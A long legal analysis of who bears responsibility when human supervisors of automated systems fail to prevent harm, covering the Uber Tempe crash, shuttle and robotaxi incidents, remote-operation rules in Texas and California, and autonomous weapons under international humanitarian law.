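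Nobody could have stopped in response to the alert, because the car travelled less than four metres in the 0.2 seconds between the alert and the impact. Earlier in the trip, Vasquez had taken three seconds to assume control after an alert that the software was disengaging, although that alert did not warn of a collision. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether anyone in her situation could reasonably respond instantly. But a careful supervisor would have been watching the road well before the alert. By the time Vasquez looked up, the car was about 18 metres from the point of impact and needed about 20 metres to stop, even with full braking and no reaction time.

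### What Uber required and what it had removed

Uber told its supervisors to watch the road and the software's behaviour, keep their hands just above the wheel and one foot just above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. It did not allow them to use phones. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and had supervised this route 73 times with the car driving itself. The training used motorised dummies to prepare supervisors for people crossing away from crosswalks, and Vasquez and her colleagues told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash.

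Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that a new tablet had made recording easier and that smaller crews would let the company run more cars. A second person might have seen Herzberg, or at least noticed that Vasquez was looking down. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

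Uber had cameras pointed at its supervisors but seldom checked the footage, and then usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 supervisors breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed Vasquez's footage. Her record was clean, and she had received a performance award a few months before the crash.

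The self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in that role. Gizmodo relayed a report by the technology publication The Information that Uber executives had ignored detailed warnings from the company's own safety staff. If that report is accurate, Uber's management already knew about the dangers.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency brakes whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system working and its sensors performing perfectly. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, more than ten times as early as the alert Vasquez received, and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds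 before. Even with no response from the driver, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three.

After the crash, Uber and Volvo resolved the technical conflict, and Uber kept Volvo's system on. Uber also removed the one-second delay before braking, restored the second supervisor and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. American courts generally do not let claimants use later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, but the changes show that better precautions were possible.

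Chiodo and colleagues use the crash to illustrate five categories of failure. The machine failed because the software did not recognise a pedestrian. The workflow failed because Uber expected too much of a person who had too little time and support. The human-machine interface failed because it let Vasquez watch a video, although the missing alert at 1.2 seconds would be an equally good example. The human failed by not paying attention. The fifth category is outside circumstances, and they include here the law's failure to hold Uber accountable afterwards.

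That last failure came after the crash, so it could not have contributed to it. A better example is Arizona's lack of oversight, which the NTSB listed as a contributing factor. When Uber began testing there, the state required only that someone inside or outside the car be able to direct it if necessary. Companies did not have to apply for permission or explain how they would keep supervisors attentive. The Volvo met federal safety standards, but no federal standard covered the self-driving software, and nobody had certified the arrangement in which Vasquez worked.

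### The charge, the plea and the settlement

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had a potential conflict of interest because the county had taken part in a safety campaign with Uber. Prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County therefore decided whether to charge the company. In a letter of 4 March 2019, they found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019) points out that they did not explain why. They also recommended expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

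The law professor Bryant Walker Smith cautioned that the letter did not exonerate Uber (WAMC, *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car*, 2019). The decision not to charge Uber also came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture. *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Stamp, 2024) argues that Arizona's courts and legislators have consistently supported criminal penalties for culpable corporations, and that Uber was guilty of negligent homicide.

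Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that the conviction is for an "undesignated felony", which the court can reduce to a misdemeanour if she completes probation. Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Unlike negligent homicide, it requires awareness of the risk but not proof that the defendant caused a death. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether she could have stopped in time, or how much of the blame belonged to Uber.

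Chiodo and colleagues state that both criminal and civil liability fell on Vasquez, citing Stamp. Stamp's abstract makes that claim only about criminal responsibility, and the public record contradicts it for civil liability. WLRN (2018) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. The terms are secret, and a settlement is not a finding of legal fault, but the family settled its claim with Uber, not with Vasquez. Uber also lost its permission to test self-driving cars in Arizona. Chiodo and colleagues are right that Uber escaped criminal punishment, but they go too far in writing that the law did not hold it accountable at all.

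### How good was the case against Vasquez?

The case for prosecuting Vasquez is that Uber paid her to watch the road and she did not. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The stream began at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so fatigue late in a long shift cannot explain it.

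Vasquez's lawyers disputed what she had been looking at. They said that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was reading a messaging app for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, but its records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. If she was reading work messages, she was still looking away from the road, but Uber would bear more of the blame for the distraction. Otherwise, the evidence that she breached her duty is convincing. Given the timing, watching the road would probably have prevented the crash.

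The case against prosecuting Vasquez is that Uber should have expected a lapse in attention. Research in aviation, industry and shipping has found that people are poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Uber also had its own evidence, having caught 18 of its supervisors using phones by February 2018. It had nevertheless removed the second employee from the car, rarely checked the cameras and left the car's own emergency brakes off. Vasquez's lawyer told the judge that it was "not a question of if but when" with only one employee in the car.

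This is strong evidence that Uber was careless too. Having seen the same lapse 18 times, Uber could hardly argue that Vasquez's inattention broke the causal link between its own decisions and Herzberg's death. But this evidence does not show that Vasquez took reasonable care, because employees can be at fault for breaking a rule even if their employer could predict that some of them would.

The NTSB described Vasquez's behaviour both as deliberate and as a typical effect of automation complacency. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, thought that 73 uneventful trips explained why she took the risk. That may be right, but she still chose to stream television at the wheel. The research on attention would be a much better defence for a supervisor who was facing the road and failed to react, because people do not choose to let their minds wander after an hour of looking at an empty road.

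Vasquez's fault does not explain why she alone was charged. She had real control over the car, so she was not simply a moral crumple zone, but she bore the whole criminal penalty for a death to which Uber had also contributed. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo treats the case as typical of a tendency to blame the users of autonomous vehicles rather than their developers. One obstacle to charging developers is causation, because they work long before an accident and other people act in between. Bo proposes asking whether a programmer could understand and foresee the risk, and whether dealing with it was part of the programmer's job.

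Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its supervisors to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, so it knew about the risk. Recognising pedestrians was also plainly part of the software's purpose. A prosecutor would still have needed to prove a gross departure from reasonable care. Uber could have replied that test software is bound to have gaps and that it had put a trained person in the car to cover them. That reply would have been more persuasive if Uber had checked whether its supervisors were watching the road.

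## Attendants aboard shuttles and robotaxis: Las Vegas, Tokyo and Austin

Vasquez had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, but some attendants aboard driverless vehicles have had neither, or have had controls they could not quickly reach. The attendants on a shuttle in Las Vegas, a shuttle in Tokyo and Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had very different powers. Tesla has since removed its attendants from the cars.

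### Las Vegas: stopped in front of a reversing truck

On 8 November 2017 a small electric shuttle began carrying passengers around a 0.6-mile loop in downtown Las Vegas. The French company Navya had built it without a steering wheel or pedals, and Keolis North America operated it. Just after noon that day, a delivery truck reversing into an alley hit the shuttle. The collision injured no one and did little damage.

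According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), the shuttle detected the truck from 45 metres away and began to slow at 30 metres. Navya had programmed it to stop 3 metres from any obstacle. When the gap was 3.1 metres and the shuttle was moving at about half a mile per hour, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button, which turned off the motor, applied three types of brakes and turned on the hazard lights. He and the passengers waved at the truck driver, and he struck the window with his palm. The truck kept coming and hit the shuttle, which had been stopped for 11 seconds.

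Pressing the button stopped the shuttle only about ten centimetres before it would have stopped by itself. In the formula for deciding when to stop, e, the share of the harm that stopping would avert, was therefore close to zero. The shuttle was now in danger because it was standing in the truck's way, and the button had switched off the motor that could have moved it.

In practice, the attendant had only on-off control, although a hand-held controller could steer the shuttle and sound its horn. The controller was in an enclosed storage space at one end of the passenger compartment, and he did not fetch it. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual control but had very little time, and that manual control was not meant for emergencies, which was also Keolis's policy.

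The NTSB attributed the collision to the truck driver, who backed into the alley expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away. Police cited the driver for improper backing. The NTSB said a contributing cause was that the attendant was not "in a position to take manual control of the vehicle in an emergency". With that wording, it described the situation Keolis had left him in without accusing him of doing anything wrong. Keolis later told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

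Stopping was the right response to a truck across the road, but the shuttle stopped too close and then had to stay there. Nevada law said an unoccupied autonomous vehicle should reach a "reasonable safe state" after a failure, which could include a complete stop, but the Las Vegas shuttle was still in danger after it had stopped. If the attendant had pressed the button when the truck was 20 metres away, the driver might well have had enough room to finish reversing. But the shuttle was slowing down as designed, and the attendant would have had to predict both where it would stop and how far back the truck would come to see the problem.

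Navya and Keolis had more time to think about reversing trucks. Keolis had tested the shuttle for three weeks before passengers boarded, and delivery trucks reverse in city centres every day. The companies could have told attendants to stop well short of a reversing vehicle, or put a horn button on the wall beside the stop button. The truck driver said he had been watching parked cars and a pedestrian on his other side. A horn might have made him look round, and an attendant already holding the controller could have sounded it in one or two of the eleven seconds available.

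If the collision had injured a passenger, a negligence claim against the attendant would have been weak, because he pressed the only button he could reach and tried to warn the driver. A claim against Keolis would have been stronger. Keolis had stated in its application for federal permission to import the shuttle that trained attendants would be positioned where they could take control if needed. That assurance is hard to reconcile with a stowed controller and a policy against using it in emergencies. Nevada had licensed the shuttle five days after Keolis submitted an application form that required it to affirm that the vehicle was safe.

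Nevada also defined the "driver" of an autonomous vehicle as whoever causes the driving system to engage. The attendant had started the shuttle, so he apparently qualified, although he had no steering wheel. He could therefore have had the duties that the law places on drivers. In a negligence claim, however, a court would have to consider his power to prevent the collision, which the definition did not increase.

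### Tokyo: an operator with a joystick

Toyota used electric shuttles called e-Palettes to carry athletes around their village at the Tokyo Olympic and Paralympic Games. On 26 August 2021 one shuttle hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor who was about to use a crossing. His cuts and bruises forced him to withdraw from his event. Toyota (2021) apologised and suspended the service.

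The e-Palette could drive itself, but a Toyota employee was controlling it at the time. In CarSifu's *Toyota halts all self-driving e-Palettes after Olympic village accident*, Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, explains that the vehicle had stopped at a T-junction and was about to turn, with the operator using a joystick, when it hit Kitazono at 1 or 2 km/h. Toyota later said, in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021), that the vehicle's sensor detected Kitazono and triggered the automatic brake. The operator also applied the emergency brake, but the vehicle touched him before stopping.

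Tokyo police concluded that the employee, not the vehicle, was at fault, and referred the employee to prosecutors in January 2022. In Japan, prosecutors decide after a referral whether to bring a charge, and they may drop a case even when they have enough evidence to convict.

Whatever the prosecutors decided, the police had a better basis for blaming this operator than anyone had for blaming the attendant in Las Vegas. The operator had more than on-off control, because the joystick let them choose when to move off and where to go. The main complaint against them would be that they set off towards an occupied crossing, which braking late does not excuse. The case is therefore of little help in judging the liability of someone who can only press stop.

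A finding that the vehicle worked properly also does not settle whether Toyota and the organisers had made the junction safe. WhichCar reported that Toyota's own inquiry found that Kitazono was walking alone and that the two guides at the crossing had been unable to warn him. Before the service resumed, Toyota made the warning sounds louder and put more crew aboard, and the village added guides. Everyone involved could have foreseen that some pedestrians in a Paralympic village would not see a vehicle coming. If one operator could not reliably watch the crossing while steering, the company that gave one person both jobs shares the fault.

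Keolis's new policy put a horn and a means of steering within attendants' reach, which also exposed them to more blame. An attendant who failed to use these controls could no longer rely on the defence available in Las Vegas, at least if Keolis had also changed its policy on manual control in emergencies and trained attendants to take control.

### Austin: from the passenger seat to an empty car

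When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The monitor could make the car pull over or stop in its lane but could not easily reach the steering wheel or pedals, and so had close to pure on-off control.

That choice can matter as much as the decision to stop. Stopping in the lane is quicker but may leave the car where other traffic can hit it, as the truck hit the shuttle in Las Vegas. Pulling over keeps the car moving for longer, which can be worse. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company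 can decide in advance what monitors should do in such cases, for example by telling them never to let the car move while someone may be underneath it.

Companies had reported 237 automated-vehicle crashes in Texas to federal regulators since 2021, according to a June 2026 count by the California State Assembly. The total covers every company, including Tesla during the months when it had monitors aboard. It does not show whether anyone in the car could have prevented a crash.

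Tesla appears to have stopped using monitors in Austin. Elon Musk, its chief executive, announced their removal in January 2026, but the whole service did not show signs of running without them until about seven months later, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), which relied on a website that tracks the cars. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) was similarly cautious. In September, Tesla launched cars without steering wheels in the city. Passengers cannot control these Cybercabs in an emergency, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026).

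When no monitor is aboard, nobody in the car is employed to watch the road. A passenger, much like a rider on an escalator, has no general duty to supervise the machine. Any employee whom a victim could accuse of reacting too slowly must be outside the car.

### Who receives the ticket

Traffic law usually assigns duties to a driver, so states that allow empty cars have had to decide who is responsible when one runs a red light. Texas at first treated the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator, solely for assessing compliance with traffic law, according to the version in FindLaw's *Texas Transportation Code* (2024). The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* changed this in 2025. The driving system itself is now the operator whenever it is engaged, including for traffic law, according to Counsel Stack's *Texas § 545.454* (2026), but police issue the citation to the vehicle's owner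 or, where state authorization is required, to the company that holds it.

That authorization is a form of certification. Under the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company must obtain it before running automated vehicles commercially, and the department can restrict or revoke it. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the 2026 rules also require emergency response plans, a requirement added after robotaxis blocked first responders.

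The change from "solely" to "including" could help a monitor. The special rule about operators previously covered only traffic offences, but the new wording lets a monitor argue more broadly that the system, not the monitor, was driving. However, a person can be negligent in watching a machine without being its operator. A ski-lift attendant owes passengers a duty because of the job, and a court could reason the same way about a monitor.

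Texas legislators also proposed a rule specifically for crashes. LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB5117* (2025) gives the text of the bill as introduced, which would treat the manufacturer of the driving system as the operator "solely for the purpose of determining liability in the event of a collision". A rule about who receives a traffic citation helps an injured person much less, because they would still have to find a defendant under ordinary law.

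A company that puts a monitor aboard may also struggle to give a consistent account of the monitor's role. The Texas act covers driving systems capable of Level 3, 4 or 5 automation, on an engineering scale that runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a human must supervise constantly and counts as the driver. If the company blames the monitor for missing an error, it comes close to describing a Level 2 system, to which the Texas rules for automated vehicles would not apply. It could consistently answer that the system was designed to drive alone and the monitor was an extra precaution, but that makes it harder to put most of the blame on the monitor.

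In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, a term that in the state's rules usually also covers the company running the fleet. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed that the car's driving posed a clear danger of injury. The notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it, under the section reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025).

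The California State Assembly gives 1 January 2026 as the starting date for these notices, but Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives 1 July. The later date is more plausible because, under the statute, the notices depended on regulations that the DMV did not adopt until 28 April.

A notice carries no set penalty. A human driver who runs a red light pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence, but the California State Assembly found it unclear what the DMV would do with a notice. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it rarely did. It can now also respond to a pattern of violations by shrinking the company's fleet, limiting where or when it operates, or requiring the company to put a test driver or support worker back in the car.

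### Remote staff and a fleet that stopped

California's rules distinguish two kinds of remote worker. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates the car in real time from another location. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal when it cannot handle a situation, or alerts it that it needs to fall back to a safe state. Under the April 2026 rules, both must be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop.

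A remote assistant therefore has more than on-off control when a car is stuck behind a double-parked van, since their advice can change where the car goes. In a sudden emergency, they may only be able to stop the car, and they may not know that anything is wrong. A car sends a request for help when its software recognises a problem. Uber's software in Tempe did not recognise that Herzberg was walking into the car's path, and a similar failure today might produce no request until it was too late. California requires manufacturers to monitor the status of every car continuously, but this is a much lighter task than watching the road ahead of each one. An assistant whose job is to answer requests is not obviously careless for missing a danger that the car never reported.

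Distance can also delay a stop. Navya's control centre in Lyon could technically drive the Las Vegas shuttle but never did, because network delay would have made remote driving unsafe. The DMV told the California State Assembly's committee that it accepts foreign driving licences for remote staff, so they can work abroad.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how remote supervision can fail even when no car crashes. With traffic signals out, Waymo robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. A stop button was useless because the cars had already stopped, and the people trying to clear the streets needed someone who could get the cars moving. There were too few remote assistants to meet the demand, however quickly each one worked.

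California's legislature responded with Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires manufacturers to have enough communications capacity and remote staff to respond immediately when someone needs support, except during wider telecommunications failures outside their control. If a commercial robotaxi has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral so that emergency workers can push it, move it as those workers direct, or turn it off and keep it still. When remote help is not enough, the manufacturer must immediately send a technician with the authority and ability to move or tow the car.

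The act also requires remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The legislature's findings express the same concern about delay for people "providing remote input", which seems to describe assistants. But the binding section covers only remote drivers, so a company can apparently still employ assistants abroad.

### What these laws leave to negligence

Senate Bill 1246 puts its penalties on companies. A city or county can seek up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or report a fleetwide breakdown, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. The money goes to the city or county, and the court may consider circumstances beyond the company's control. A violation of the act's operating rules "is not a crime".

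None of this gives remote staff immunity. The clause about crimes covers only violations of the operating rules, so prosecutors could still charge someone under the general criminal law, as Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez. The operating rules also neither create nor abolish an injured person's claim. The Texas rule on citations establishes who is responsible for a traffic offence, but it does not settle whether a monitor owed anyone a duty of care.

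Suppose a robotaxi stops across the exit of a fire station, and a remote assistant sees the request for help but ignores it for forty minutes while someone nearby dies waiting for an ambulance. The city could seek its penalty from the company. The family could separately argue that the assistant was negligent and that the company is liable as the employer, but they would have to prove that an earlier response would have saved the person. If the assistant had been working through a queue of thirty other calls, the negligence claim against the assistant would be much weaker, and the family would do better to argue that the company had employed too few people.

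Liability could also depend on who employs the technician. Senate Bill 1246 allows manufacturers to use technicians from outside firms, and companies that hire independent contractors are generally not liable for the contractors' carelessness. A manufacturer might therefore owe the city a penalty because a technician arrived late, but argue that only the contractor should compensate anyone the technician injured while moving the car. The victim could reply that the manufacturer was careless in choosing or instructing the contractor, or that it could not delegate a duty the legislature had placed on it.

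The new reporting duties may help claimants show who was at fault. Under the April rules, companies must report how long an immobilised car stood in a traffic lane, what they tried before someone drove it away, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle. From July 2028 they must also keep records of how quickly technicians respond. Figures showing that delays were routine across a fleet are good evidence against the company, and an assistant accused of one slow response can also use them in their defence.

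## Weapons that an operator can only launch or call off

Whoever activates a weapon needs a lawful reason every time, because a weapon that works properly destroys something. A shuttle attendant rarely has to justify starting the shuttle, since it harms nobody unless it malfunctions. Blame for starting the system therefore comes first here, though it mattered little in the road cases.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For example, a drone might circle over an area until its software recognises a tank. Armies usually call the weapon's supervisor its operator. The operator may know only what kind of object the weapon will attack and roughly where it will search.

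### The duty to check an attack and to cancel it

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, turns this into specific duties for people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

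Article 57 also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty extends beyond planners, so it can bind an operator who only carries out the attack. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it recorded its understanding that the duty binds only people who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack.

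The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its casebook that the practical meaning of these precautions is often controversial. With autonomous weapons, much depends on the word "apparent". If a drone sends back pictures that show the operator it has targeted a school bus, the operator must call it off. If the drone sends nothing, the operator may never learn of the mistake. Bo cites allegations that Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020 could attack without a data connection to their operators. If so, the operators might have had no way to call them off after launch.

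Choosing the weapon is itself a precaution, so an army cannot avoid responsibility under the duty to cancel simply by buying weapons that nobody can recall. A commander who sends an unrecallable drone over a busy town when a recallable one was available may have broken Article 57 at the moment of launch.

### Intent, knowledge and the commander

A breach of Article 57 can make a state responsible without making the operator a criminal. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries only individuals, and Article 30 of its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute*, sets a high standard for their state of mind. Unless another rule provides otherwise, a person must act with intent and knowledge. The person must mean to cause the consequences or be aware that they will occur "in the ordinary course of events".

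Carelessness does not meet that standard. Suppose an operator launches a weapon at an ambulance, believing it to be a radar truck. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. An honest mistake can exclude responsibility even if ten more seconds of checking would have corrected it. On the road, a similar lapse could support a negligence claim, or a prosecution if it were bad enough.

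Recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, lies between carelessness and intent. According to Bo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the war crime of indiscriminate attack, but lawyers still dispute whether it is enough under the Rome Statute. The dispute matters for autonomous weapons because an operator will usually know only that the weapon might hit civilians.

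Command responsibility under Article 28 has a lower threshold. Military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, and if the crimes resulted from their failure to control those forces properly. For civilian superiors, such as the head of a company that flies drones for an army, a prosecutor must prove that they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

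Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which can hold commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes, only partly closes the gap in responsibility. A weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If its operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Article 28 is more useful when operators repeatedly launch drones into a market knowing that the software will attack the stallholders, and their commander ignores the reports.

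It is also unclear how the Rome Statute applies to an operator who launches a weapon lawfully, then sees it turn towards civilians and deliberately lets it continue. The statute has no general rule on crimes by omission. A prosecutor could argue that the attack was still under way and that the operator was now directing it at civilians, but would have to persuade the court that failing to press a button counts as directing an attack.

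### The Patriot battery and the British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, instantly killing the pilot and navigator. A Patriot battery is a ground unit that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

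The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their rules of engagement allowed it in self-defence. The system had classified the target, so in practice they could only launch or hold fire.

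The classification was wrong because the system's criteria were very broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The army had fully trained the crew, but had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

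The battery's crew also knew little about the airspace around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the missile system made its own decisions. The crew lacked the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircraft's crew did not know about. If that failure had disabled the whole system, the missing codes would have made no difference, but the board concluded that their absence made the accident more likely.

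If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Suppose that waiting would have shown for certain what was coming, but would have raised the chance of a real missile killing ten people at the battery by 10 percentage points. The expected cost of waiting is then one death if the missile is real. Firing at once costs two lives if the target is a friendly aircraft. With q as the probability that the missile is real, waiting is better when

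q × 1 < (1 − q) × 2

which means when q is below two-thirds. These figures are invented, but they show what the crew most needed to know, which was how often that symbol was wrong. Their training had taught them to treat q as close to 1.

The board found that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement, and the summary blames no individual. It lists eight groups of contributory factors, including the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the battery's isolation. Some factors arose at least partly on the British side, such as the fault in the Tornado and misleading instructions about flying without working identification. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

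Holding fire would probably have saved two lives, but a negligence case against the crew would have been weak, because a reasonable crew with the same training and display and one minute to decide would probably have fired too. The case against the people who chose the criteria and sent the battery into service without its communications equipment would have been stronger, since they had much longer to think. A civil claim might still have failed, because American law bars claims against the government arising from the armed forces' combatant activities in wartime. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court applied that rule after the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and also rejected claims against companies involved in building the ship's air-defence system.

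The war-crimes rules described above protect civilians and other people whom an attacker must not target. They do not generally cover a mistaken attack on an allied warplane, so the Tornado case did not test them. But the broad criteria that matched the Tornado could just as easily have matched an airliner.

### When a programmer is responsible

Programmers wrote the software that classified a descending Tornado jet as a missile, and Bo argues that programmers can have enough control over a weapon to be criminally responsible for what it does.

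Bo starts with the usual test of causation, which is whether the harm would have happened without the accused person's conduct. Almost everyone who helped build a weapon would count as a cause under that test, so Bo applies the same two limits as for self-driving cars, foreseeable risk and the scope of the programmer's job. Someone who wrote the target-recognition software could therefore be responsible for a predictable recognition error, but not for a broken radio. Programmers who change the target settings shortly before or during an operation may also be able to foresee the risks of that attack.

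Bo would generally not attribute harm to programmers when it results from signal jamming, unforeseeable hacking or an enemy's unexpected change of tactics. Bo also tends to excuse them when other people mislabelled the data used to train the software. That seems too generous if testing was part of the programmer's job, because a test on correctly labelled images would expose many such errors.

In the Patriot case, whoever set the criteria could plausibly meet Bo's test for causation. The coalition had procedures for aircraft whose identification systems had failed, so it was foreseeable that a friendly aircraft might not answer a query. But if the army, not the manufacturer, decided to keep worldwide criteria for a war against Iraq, the programmers could argue that adapting the criteria was the army's job.

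The harder problem is the programmer's state of mind. Bo accepts that negligence is not enough for a war crime, and that most of the likely cases would fail if recklessness were not enough either. A programmer who should have foreseen an error, or who foresaw that it might happen, did not necessarily know that it would. Bo's account of causation is persuasive, but it would produce few convictions at the ICC unless the court accepted recklessness. But if a programmer deliberately hid a fault so that an unsuspecting operator would kill civilians, Article 25 of the Rome Statute could apply, because it covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even if that person is innocent.

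A rival view is that whoever activates a weapon accepts its known risks. The operator or commander chooses when and where to use the weapon and can decide not to launch it, while the programmer may not know where an army will use it. Someone who releases a weapon they know to be unpredictable is in the same position as a zoo manager who lets out a tiger.

Nobody can accept a risk they have not heard of. Suppose tests show that a weapon mistakes ambulances for army trucks in dusty conditions. An operator who launches it near a hospital in a dust storm has accepted that risk if the manual describes the fault, but not if the programmer saw the results and left them out. The view that activation means acceptance is therefore right about risks that the army and manufacturer have explained, and Bo's argument is most useful for those they have not. The operator and the programmer can both be responsible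 if the operator ignored a warning about a fault that the programmer should have fixed.

### What an operator must know before activation

An operator who cannot supervise each strike needs to know before launch what the weapon will treat as a target. This target profile might be the shape of a tank or the signal from a radar. Some profiles are much safer than others. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts tanks and military radars, which are military by nature, with a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. The bus may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

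The same example shows why the operator must know how long the weapon will search. An operator who checked the area at noon knows little about who will be there at six. The operator must also know what else is in the area, because the share of civilian targets depends on that as well as on the weapon's error rate. Suppose a weapon recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. In an area with 5 military and 500 civilian vehicles, it would select on average 4.75 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so about half of its targets would be civilian. In an empty desert, the same weapon might make no such mistakes.

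If the weapon can make only one strike, the operator knows it has a roughly even chance of hitting civilians, which is strong evidence of recklessness. If it keeps striking until it finds no more targets, the operator knows it will almost certainly hit several civilian vehicles, and a prosecutor could argue that the operator had the knowledge Article 30 requires. An operator who has seen only the 1% figure might honestly believe the attack is safe, so the manufacturer should test the weapon in realistic conditions and the army should work out what the results mean for each area.

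The operator must know whether recall works, how long it takes and whether an enemy can jam it. A recall that takes twenty seconds is too slow if the weapon strikes five seconds after selecting a target. A recalled drone also needs a safe state to enter. If it destroys itself in the air, the operator must know where the pieces will fall.

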